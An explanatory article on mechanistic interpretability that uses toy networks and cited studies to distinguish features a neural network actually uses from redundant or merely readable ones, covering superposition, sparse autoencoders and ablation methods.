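# Telling the features a neural network uses from redundant and incidental ones

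## Background: features, superposition and ablation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and how they produce the output. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the fact that a sentence is in French. Finding a feature is a separate task from showing that the network's performance depends on it, and both tasks rely on a few ideas about how networks store information.

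### Features as directions

In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and the constants. The layer outputs a list of numbers called activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. A layer with *d* neurons therefore assigns every input a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space.

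Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in that space. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built such directions for Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get the direction for "afraid", they averaged the activations over all the "afraid" stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The result points from the typical story towards the frightened ones. They then removed from it the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text. Projecting the activations for a new input onto the final direction gives a single number, the feature's reading on that input. When the researchers gave the model a message about having taken Tylenol for back pain and changed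 only the dose, the emotion readings changed with it. Since the words hardly changed, the directions evidently track something about what the message means.

If several features are present at once, the activation vector *h* is, on this picture, the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis, a working model with known exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to quantities that language models represent along curves and to concepts that take up several dimensions.

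The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first is any function of the input, but this includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is any property that people understand, but this excludes properties nobody understands yet, and a network may have learned some of these, for example about proteins. The third, which they loosely adopted, is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

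### Superposition

In the simplest network, each feature would have its own neuron. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sometimes this matters little. Shi and colleagues describe two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. If both features are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both, but the two directions stay at right angles and no information is lost.

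The more troublesome cause is a shortage of dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than *d* features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example of superposition, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability *p* and otherwise absent (0), and the number stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of *h* serves as the estimate of the first feature, and the positive part of −*h* as the estimate of the second. Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, in which case *h* is 0 and both look absent. That happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing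 "absent" for the other gives an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing the number is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and much better for rare features. At p = 0.05, the expected squared error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. Taking the positive part, which is a nonlinear step, is essential because the best linear estimate recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

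Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training arrives at arrangements of this kind. Their network is a toy model: it is tiny, its data are artificial, and its features are ground-truth features, which the researchers know to be there because they put them there. The input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each one is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* dimensions, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to unpack it:

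h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The *i*-th column of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*. The second step uses the same matrix, transposed, so the network reads each feature by projecting *h* onto that feature's own direction, adding a constant from the list *b* (the bias) and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the sum over all features of

Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is an importance that the researchers assign. The target, in other words, is to reproduce every input feature. Any feature with an importance above zero matters to this task by construction, which is convenient for studying storage and rather unlike the situation in a language model.

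Representing one more feature lowers the loss, but letting its direction overlap with others raises the loss, because each active feature then disturbs the readings of the features it overlaps with (interference). Which effect is larger depends on how sparse the features are. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network trained on dense data gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

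When the five features are equally important and each is present on 5% of inputs, their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart, so for directions of length 1 the overlaps are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the five raw readings, before bias and ReLU, when each feature present has the value 1.

| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
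|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one feature present, the ReLU correctly sets the two readings of −0.81 to 0 but leaves two false readings of 0.31. The trained network reduces these with a slightly negative bias, and its directions are slightly longer than 1 to offset the bias's effect on the true reading. With two neighbours present, each reads 1.31 instead of 1, which is a tolerable error. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) also uses this example. The error in the last row is serious, because the readings of the two features that are present nearly vanish and feature 2, which is absent, gives the strongest reading. But two or more features occur together on only about 2% of inputs at this sparsity, so these errors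 have little effect on the network's overall performance.

Features that overlap in this way are entangled, meaning that reading or changing one disturbs another. Features can also be entangled because they tend to occur together. In the toy model, when two features were always present or absent together and there was room for only one direction, training merged them into a direction representing their sum, so anyone inspecting the network would find only one feature.

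We don't yet know how far any of this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise, and suspected that the neat polygons are partly peculiar to their model.

### Sparse autoencoders

In the toy model one can read the feature directions straight off the columns of *W*. A trained language model offers no such matrix, and nobody has a list of its features. Researchers have to estimate the directions from the activations. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time:

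h ≈ ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K, with nearly all of the z's equal to zero

Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction dⱼ and an activation zⱼ that the autoencoder computes from *h* for each input. Standard training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions instead keep only the largest few activations. This sparsity makes the dictionary informative, because without it an autoencoder with thousands of spare directions could rebuild *h* perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless.

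L0 and explained variance measure an autoencoder's performance. L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero activation, usually averaged over inputs. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs *h*. It is 1 when ĥ always equals *h*, and 0 when the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average activation every time. A larger L0 makes it easier to explain more variance, so there is a trade-off between keeping L0 low and explained variance high.

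In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. That is 32 latents for each of the layer's 2,304 dimensions. They set L0 at values between 80 and 320. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance. One of the latents was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

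Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call such dictionary entries "features". The separate word "latent" is useful because a latent is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong even when explained variance is high. The training objective also has no term for the original network's task. It counts every part of the activations that varies, whether or not any later layer uses it.

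### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to learn what a part of a network contributes, by removing the part and seeing what changes. The part may be a neuron, a whole block of a layer, a latent or a direction. For example, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the components of several language models that seemed to matter most for a task, set their outputs to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on 200 held-out examples. Removing almost any component does some damage, so they compared this drop with the drop from removing an equally large random set of other components of the same types.

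A network cannot run with a hole in it, so "removing" a part always means putting some other value in its place. There are three usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the part's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output the part had on some other input.

The choice of replacement value can change the result of an ablation. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. Only the difference of 2 carries information about the input. Zero ablation removes that difference, but it also removes a constant of 10 that later layers have always received, and the network may break for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the output to 11, which removes the difference and leaves the constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust (2024)* notes that, in general, mean and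 resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep the network closer to its usual activations. Still, this neuron never outputs 11. Resample ablation gives 10 or 12, regardless of the current input, and *The Hydra Effect (2023)* favours it because every replacement is a value that occurs naturally. It takes more work because the damage has to be averaged over many replacements.

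Superposition complicates all three. Zero-ablating a direction means subtracting from *h* its projection onto that direction. Doing this to feature 1 of the pentagon collapses the plane to a line. Features 3 and 4 shrink to 0.59 of their length, and features 2 and 3 now point the same way, so direction no longer distinguishes them. If the network then performs worse, this damage to the other features is part of the reason, along with the loss of feature 1.

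A sparse autoencoder may produce tens of thousands of latents for one layer, and other methods produce their own lists. Some entries correspond to features the task depends on, some to features that can be read from the activations but play no part in the task, and some to redundant copies that can each be removed alone without harming performance. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature that is easy to describe in words is not necessarily one the network uses. We therefore need to ask which entries in any such list the network needs for its task.

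## What makes a feature used, incidental or redundant

To say that a network needs a feature is to make a causal claim, and researchers sometimes support it with evidence for a weaker one. Four properties are easy to confuse:

- A feature is *readable* if a simple classifier can recover its value from the activations.
- A part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, is *able to change the output* if altering that part alone can alter the output.
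- A set of parts is *necessary* for a task if removing the whole set makes performance worse.
- A set of parts is *sufficient* for a task if the network still performs well after the removal of everything outside the set.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how such claims differ, using the example of a language model that refuses some requests. A classifier may be able to predict refusals from one layer's activations even if an earlier layer causes both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Other parts of the model may still produce refusals independently of that layer.

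### A six-unit example

The following network is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent, and each equals 0 or 1 with probability ½. Its task is to output x₁ + x₂. It has six hidden units:

h₁ = x₁

h₂ = h₃ = x₂

h₄ = h₅ = h₆ = x₃

output = h₁ + min(1, h₂ + h₃) + 0·h₄ + h₅ − h₆

The cap of 1 stops the network from counting x₂ twice, and h₅ and h₆ cancel each other out, so the intact network makes no errors. The table gives the mean squared error after removing various units. Its last column uses a fourth kind of replacement value, the constant that gives the lowest error, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed. When two units are resampled together, both take their values from the same other input.

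| Units removed | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h₂ or h₃ alone | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h₂ and h₃ together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₅ or h₆ alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| h₅ and h₆ together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero-ablating h₁, for example, makes the output wrong by 1 on the half of inputs where x₁ is 1, so the mean squared error is 0.5. Mean ablation makes the output wrong by ½ on every input, so the mean squared error is 0.25.

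In this network, x₁ is a used feature, meaning that performance on the stated task depends on it, so removing every copy of it (here just h₁) makes performance worse. x₂ is also used, because removing h₂ and h₃ together makes performance worse whatever values replace them. It is redundant too, meaning that several parts of the network carry it and removing any one of them has little or no effect on performance. The task therefore requires x₂ but does not require h₂ or h₃ individually. x₃ is incidental, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations but no later computation relevant to the task depends on it.

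### Readable features

A classifier could recover all three inputs from the hidden units without error, so readability does not distinguish them. Signal strength does not show which features matter to the task either. Every unit has the same variance and half of the units carry x₃, so x₃ accounts for half the variance of the activations, although it is the only feature irrelevant to the task. A sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct these activations would have a larger error if it left out x₃ than if it left out either of the other two.

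Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar mismatch in trained networks. They trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of bits, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned to compute both without error, and each property had the same role in determining its output, yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A classifier could even read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

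Reading a feature from a network's activations therefore does not show that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that networks encoded grammatical properties their training task did not require, and described such properties as "incidentally encoded".

### Changing the output and improving it

Zero-ablating either h₁ or h₅ raises the error to 0.5. But the network still works if both h₅ and h₆ are removed. Removing only one causes errors because nothing cancels the other.

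This pair is a small example of what Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called an interpretability illusion. The sum h₅ + h₆ varies with x₃ but doesn't affect the output, so its direction is "disconnected". The difference h₅ − h₆ feeds straight into the output but is always 0, so its direction is "dormant". The h₅ axis lies halfway between these directions, so copying the value of h₅ from an input with x₃ = 1 into a run with x₃ = 0 changes both the sum and the difference, and the output rises by 1. The rise comes from making the difference nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally, so the experiment can wrongly suggest that the network uses x₃ here. Makelov and colleagues also found directions of this kind in a real language model.

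A part can also affect the output in normal running but make the network worse at its task. Suppose we keep the same six-unit network but change the target to x₁ alone. The network's error is now 0.5, and zero-ablating h₂ and h₃ together reduces it to 0. For this task, x₂ is harmful rather than used or incidental.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for harmful parts in three language models of about 3 billion parameters. They zero-ablated up to three attention heads at a time, which move information between positions in the text. They chose the heads using one set of examples and measured accuracy on another. In SmolLM3, ablating the best set of heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. The other eleven combinations of model and task gained between 1.3 and 6.3 percentage points.

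Training can leave a part in place that harms one task if it helps on another. Nguyen and colleagues show how with two tasks that share an input *U*, which is 1 or −1 with equal chance. Task A should ignore *U*, while task B should multiply it by a number *a* and add it to the answer. Their simplified model has to apply the same multiplier to *U* on both tasks, and the best compromise is a/2, which gives an expected squared error of a²/4 on each task. Removing the attention head that carries *U* lowers the error on task A to 0 but raises the error on task B to a². This doubles the average error, so keeping the head is better overall even though it harms task A. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains the gains in the real models.

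### Necessary parts and sufficient sets

Zero-ablating the six units one at a time gives errors of 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A researcher who trusted these numbers would keep h₁, h₅ and h₆ and discard the rest. The remaining network would output x₁ and have an error of 0.5, even though h₁ and h₂ alone solve the task. The test gives the same result for a spare copy (h₂) as for a unit that nothing reads (h₄).

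Philosophers of causation call the problem with spare copies overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller concludes that researchers may have to search over sets of a network's parts, but the number of sets doubles with every part added. Six units have 64 subsets, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹.

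It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has some visible effect. Researchers already knew by then of backup parts that take over only after another part fails.

Sufficiency tests can expose copies that necessity tests miss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In activation patching, researchers run a network on two prompts, one that produces the behaviour of interest (clean) and one that does not (corrupted), and copy some activations from one run into the other. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a part is necessary. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run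 tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the behaviour needs A *and* B, the necessity test finds both, and the sufficiency test finds neither on its own. If A *or* B is enough, the sufficiency test finds both, and the necessity test finds neither on its own. In the six-unit network, h₂ and h₃ form an "or" gate, so copying either one from a run with x₂ = 1 into a run with x₂ = 0 restores the missing 1.

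Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In this example, the smallest sufficient sets are {h₁, h₂} and {h₁, h₃}, so h₁ is necessary but not sufficient alone, and h₂ belongs to a smallest sufficient set without being necessary. The sets must be the smallest ones because {h₁, h₂, h₄} is also sufficient, even though h₄ contributes nothing.

BERT, an older language model, provides an example of sufficiency without much necessity. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) identified a set of neurons that help a classifier tell machine-written text from human text, and the set passed a sufficiency test. But for five of the six text generators in the study, mean-ablating the whole set lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, while removing random neurons lowered it by up to 0.06. Other neurons most likely carry much the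 same information, although the study treats these drops as a lower bound on how necessary the selected neurons are.

A mismatch between the tests can help find a hidden copy. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) compares the effect of ablating a part in the full network and in a stripped-down network that contains only the supposedly important parts. Zero-ablating h₂ adds no error in the full six-unit network, but adds 0.5 when only h₁ and h₂ remain. The difference shows that something other than h₁ and h₂ can replace h₂ in the full network.

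A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when units are added to it. Adding h₅ to {h₁, h₂} brings in x₃ with nothing to cancel it, and the error rises from 0 to 0.5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which every set that includes the important parts must be sufficient. {h₁, h₂} fails this standard, while {h₁, h₂, h₅, h₆} meets it but includes two units that the task does not need.

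### What a verdict is relative to

The replacement value can affect a verdict in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion (losing information about the current input) and spoofing (inserting false information). Mean-ablating h₂ and h₃ together sets each to ½, so their sum is 1 and the network behaves as though x₂ were 1 on every input, with an error of 0.5. With the best constants, which sum to ½, the error is 0.25. Deletion causes this error, which no choice of constants can avoid, and spoofing causes the other 0.25 under mean ablation.

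Spoofing can cause more of an ablation's damage than the loss of the component's information does. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and other components of the language model GPT-2 small on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, replacing the output with the least damaging constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation.

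Some necessity results still hold up when the replacement values change. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared three replacement values and found that its necessity measurements hardly changed, while its sufficiency measurements changed severalfold. This may be partly because a sufficiency test replaces most of the network, so the choice of values has more chances to cause errors. Even in the six-unit network, keeping only {h₁, h₂} gives no error if zeros replace the other units and an error of 0.125 if means do.

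The verdict also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. If x₂ happens to be 1 in every test example, mean and resample ablation of h₂ and h₃ change nothing, but zero ablation makes every answer wrong by 1. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons cut the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because the neurons were nearly constant across the questions. The model depends on their steady output, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they carry information about any particular city. With zero ablation alone, they would have seemed to be part of the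 model's knowledge of capitals.

In activation patching, the second prompt determines which feature an experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence about the Louvre finds the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the original sentence finds the parts that deal with the language, and may miss those that recall the location.

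Changing only the task can change which parts of a network are necessary. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports this for a network whose wiring follows a map of a biological nervous system. Whether a set of neurons counts as sufficient also depends on how much error the researcher accepts. Some alternative sets of 148 and 149 neurons counted as sufficient only under a looser tolerance.

Finally, the result depends on how the researcher divides the network into parts. Zero-ablating h₅ or h₆ does damage, but zero-ablating their sum or their difference does none, so the false alarm disappears if the researcher treats those as the parts instead. Li and Subramani found a large effect of this kind in language models. When they worked with attention heads and whole blocks, the parts that mattered were largely the same from one example of a task to the next. But under one method of selection, removing a task's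 own parts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those selected for other tasks. When they worked with individual neurons, removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but few of the same neurons mattered from one example to the next. Parts of either kind can be necessary for a task such as addition without amounting to a mechanism for it.

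### Useful groupings and steps of the computation

A feature can pass all of these tests without being a step in the network's computation. For example, a hypothetical image classifier has to name one of four objects: a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. One of its layers represents colour along one direction (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape along another at right angles to it (1 for a cube, −1 for an egg). The next layer uses the colour and shape to pick the name.

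The obvious description of the first layer uses two variables, colour and shape. The four objects sit at the corners of a square, so a dictionary with one latent for each corner is just as accurate. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the dictionary of corners because it has a lower sparsity penalty. The autoencoder's latents usually cannot take negative values, so describing a red cube by colour and shape takes two active latents, "red" and "cube", each with the value 1. Describing it by its corner takes one latent with the value √2. If all the directions have length 1, the penalty is proportional to 2 for colour and shape and about 1.41 for the corner.

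The "red cube" latent is readable, and replacing another object's latent with it, set to √2, changes the network's answer. Removing it ruins performance on red cubes because that removes both colour and shape. By the definition above, "red cube" is therefore a used feature, even though the network processes colour and shape separately until it picks the name. With a large enough dictionary, each latent might correspond to a single training picture.

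Such groupings can still be useful if the network behaves in much the same way within each of the four groups, because a researcher can then check four cases instead of every picture. They are less helpful for predicting the effect of a change. Reversing the colour direction turns red cubes into blue cubes and red eggs into blue eggs. This is a single edit to colour, but describing it by object makes it look like two unrelated swaps.

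## Incidental features: structure the network carries but does not use

The autoencoder in the last example would learn one latent per object whatever the next layer did with colour and shape, because its training data contain nothing about the next layer. Every method that works only from the activations of one layer has this limitation. That includes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The argument against relying on such methods has three premises:

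1. A layer's activations are a function of the input, so patterns in the data tend to reappear in the activations, whether or not any later computation depends on them.
2. Real data contain far more patterns than a network of limited size can exploit.
3. Two networks can have identical activations at one layer and do different things with them, so the activations alone cannot show which patterns a network uses.

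These methods therefore describe the activations rather than the network, and their output may mix used features with incidental ones in unknown proportions. The first premise needs a qualification, because a layer can also discard information, and how much it discards has to be measured. The third premise is a logical claim, which the last of the four examples below proves.

### Four examples

Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y. In all of its training data y equals sin x, so the data lie on a curve, but the network does not use this relationship and adds any two numbers correctly. If its first layer passes x and y on unchanged, a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer may well give each stretch of the curve its own latent. Those latents would reflect a regularity in the data that plays no part in the network's computation.

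Looking at a second layer doesn't necessarily help. If that layer only rotates the plane, the curve is present before and after. A transcoder (a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input) could still describe the rotation one stretch of the curve at a time.

*The mismatched dictionary.* Now suppose the network does use position along a curve that winds through ten dimensions. Later layers respond to 100 directions. Most of these cover long stretches of the curve, and a few cover very short stretches where small differences in position affect the output. An autoencoder with 500 latents will cut the curve into 500 pieces, placing the cuts to lower its reconstruction error, and few of the pieces will match any of the network's 100 directions.

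*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates this with points on a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents each divide the circle into arcs, and the arcs are finer when there are more latents. If the circle has radius 1 and only one latent is active at a time, the largest squared error with *n* evenly spaced latents is sin²(180°/n), which is 0.5 for 4 latents, 0.15 for 8 and 0.02 for 24. Extra latents always reduce the error, so the fineness of the arcs reflects the number of latents and does not show how finely the network divides the circle. The extra latents may also leave fewer latents for rarer features.

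When one object is in view, a dictionary with latents for whole objects, such as "red square", is sparser than one with separate latents for colour and shape, as in the egg-and-cube example. But if three colours and three shapes are present at once, a dictionary with a latent for every colour–shape pair has nine active latents, while separate latents need only six, so a well-tuned autoencoder would tend to learn colour and shape separately. What the autoencoder learns depends on the statistics of the data, and in either case later layers could be using the pairs or the separate properties.

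*Ten neurons that compute x².* A layer of ReLU neurons cannot square a number directly, but it can add up bent lines that together follow the curve of x². Ten neurons are enough to do this exactly for whole numbers from 0 to 10:

hᵢ = ReLU(x − i), for i = 0, 1, …, 9

output = h₀ + 2(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₉)

For x = 3, the first three neurons output 3, 2 and 1, and the result is 3 + 2(2 + 1) = 9. The output depends only on the projection of the ten activations onto one direction, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Moving the activations along any of the nine directions perpendicular to it does not change the output.

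PCA does not find that direction. If x is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, the direction of greatest variance accounts for 96% of the variance, but it points about 35° away from the one the network uses. Nothing in an autoencoder's training objective favours the used direction either.

Changing the output weights to 1 for h₀ and 0 for the other neurons makes the network output x instead of x². The hidden activations stay the same on every input, so any method that uses only these activations must give the same answer for both networks, even though the networks use different directions. This establishes the third premise, and more data or a better autoencoder would not change this.

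In a network this small, one can read the used direction off the output weights. That becomes much harder when many such computations share neurons. Suppose a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results into 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then helps compute 20 functions on average, so the ten-dimensional spaces spanned by each function's neurons overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each space matters. A dictionary trained on this layer could contain many latents that respond to sensible-looking groups of inputs and still miss the directions that later layers read. The first sign of this might be that the latents' effects on the next layer seem too complicated to understand.

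### Objections

Researchers can check a dictionary by changing a latent and seeing whether the output changes. Such intervention tests would reveal the nine unused directions in the x² network. A reliable test would also help researchers choose between decomposition methods.

But such a test can pass the wrong latents. Removing a latent will affect the output if the latent points close to a used direction or bundles used features together. In the x + y network, removing the latent for one stretch of the curve removes x and y on those inputs and ruins the answer, so the latent looks used even though the network does not use the curve. To notice the mistake, the researcher would have to know what the output should be after the edit. Testing a list of candidates also cannot add a feature that the list lacks. A researcher who uses the results to build a new dictionary is no longer working from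 activations alone, and so concedes the argument's main point, that activations alone are not enough.

Another objection is that a dictionary can be useful without matching the network's own variables. The latents "red square" and "red circle" together cover every red object, so their combined effects on later layers include whatever effect redness has. If people can understand the latents, perhaps it doesn't matter that the network uses different variables.

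This defence applies equally well to individual neurons, which represent the activations with no reconstruction error. In principle, one can work out everything else from them by studying the later layers, but this is hard, which is why researchers turned to dictionaries. I think the defence is still partly right. Most neurons don't match recognisable concepts, and a dictionary whose entries do is good evidence of which concepts can be read from the activations. However, it is poor evidence of which ones the network uses.

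A single layer's activations do not determine which features a network uses, so finding those features requires information about the computation, which can come from later layers, gradients or the weights. Parameter decomposition uses the weights. Weights alone are not sufficient either, since we cannot work out what A and B are from the weights of a classifier that separates them. This argument also does not establish how many of the latents in a real dictionary are incidental, which depends on how much unused structure trained networks retain.

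### How much unused structure survives training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured this in networks where they controlled which properties of the input mattered. They generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to identify a single property, such as shape, from seven possible values. The other two properties varied independently of it, so they were useless for the task. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers to read all three properties from its upper layers. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

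Much of the structure was there before training. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with random weights, and shape and texture were readable above chance. Training made the target property more readable and the other two less readable, though still above chance. The pattern was the same for images in which small copies of one letter formed a different large letter. Both letters were readable from the untrained network with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

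These results support a weaker form of the first premise, since training removed only some of the unused information. They also show that chance is the wrong baseline for judging whether a network has learned a feature. A classifier can read texture well above chance from a network trained on shape, even though texture was easier to read before training.

A network can leave a property unused even when it predicts the right answer. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which colour and shape matched perfectly, so either one gave the label. After training, colour could be read almost perfectly from the network, but shape was harder to read from some layers than before training.

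Another experiment tested the same competition in small networks that received lists of 32 bits. The label agreed 90% of the time with a hard property (whether exactly one of two particular bits was 1) and between 50% and 100% of the time with an easy property that a single layer can compute. When the easy property agreed with the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one, although the hard one predicted the label better.

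Hermann and Lampinen could recover the value of a single input bit from these networks with about 80% accuracy, even when the property computed from that part of the list did not help predict the label. They could recover the hard property reliably only when the network relied on it, and more powerful, nonlinear classifiers did little better. The incidental features were mostly simple ones close to the raw input. A recoverable feature is therefore better evidence of use when it takes several steps to compute, at least in networks like these.

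It is not proof, because a network can also compute something, use it and carry it further than it is needed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an example in vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, and one extra vector that gathers information for the final answer. In the last layer, linear classifiers could accurately read the count from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the answer, plausibly because attention no longer moves information from them to the extra vector by then. In the middle layers, the patches did influence the answer, although the count was only weakly readable from them.

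Language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments that removed a readable property and measured the effect on behaviour. These experiments found that a property's readability does not necessarily match its importance to the task.

Applying the 2020 percentages to language models would be a mistake. A classifier that only has to name a shape does not need colour, but a language model has to continue every kind of text, and few properties of a text are useless for all of it. Many features that are incidental to one stated task will be used for another, so the proportion of incidental features is hard even to define for the model as a whole.

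### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

An untrained network performs no task, so it uses no features. If a method produces equally convincing latents for trained and untrained networks, how convincing a latent looks is not evidence that the network uses it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

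- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token on the way in) left in place
- the model's actual starting weights, from before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

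In the control, the same word has a different vector each time it appears, so a latent should have nothing consistent to respond to.

They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, with 64 latents for each dimension of the layer and 32 active at a time. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explain each one from examples of text that activated it. They then gave Llama passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the explanation whether the marks matched the latent's real activations. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

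For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar. The overlap was weaker in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers.

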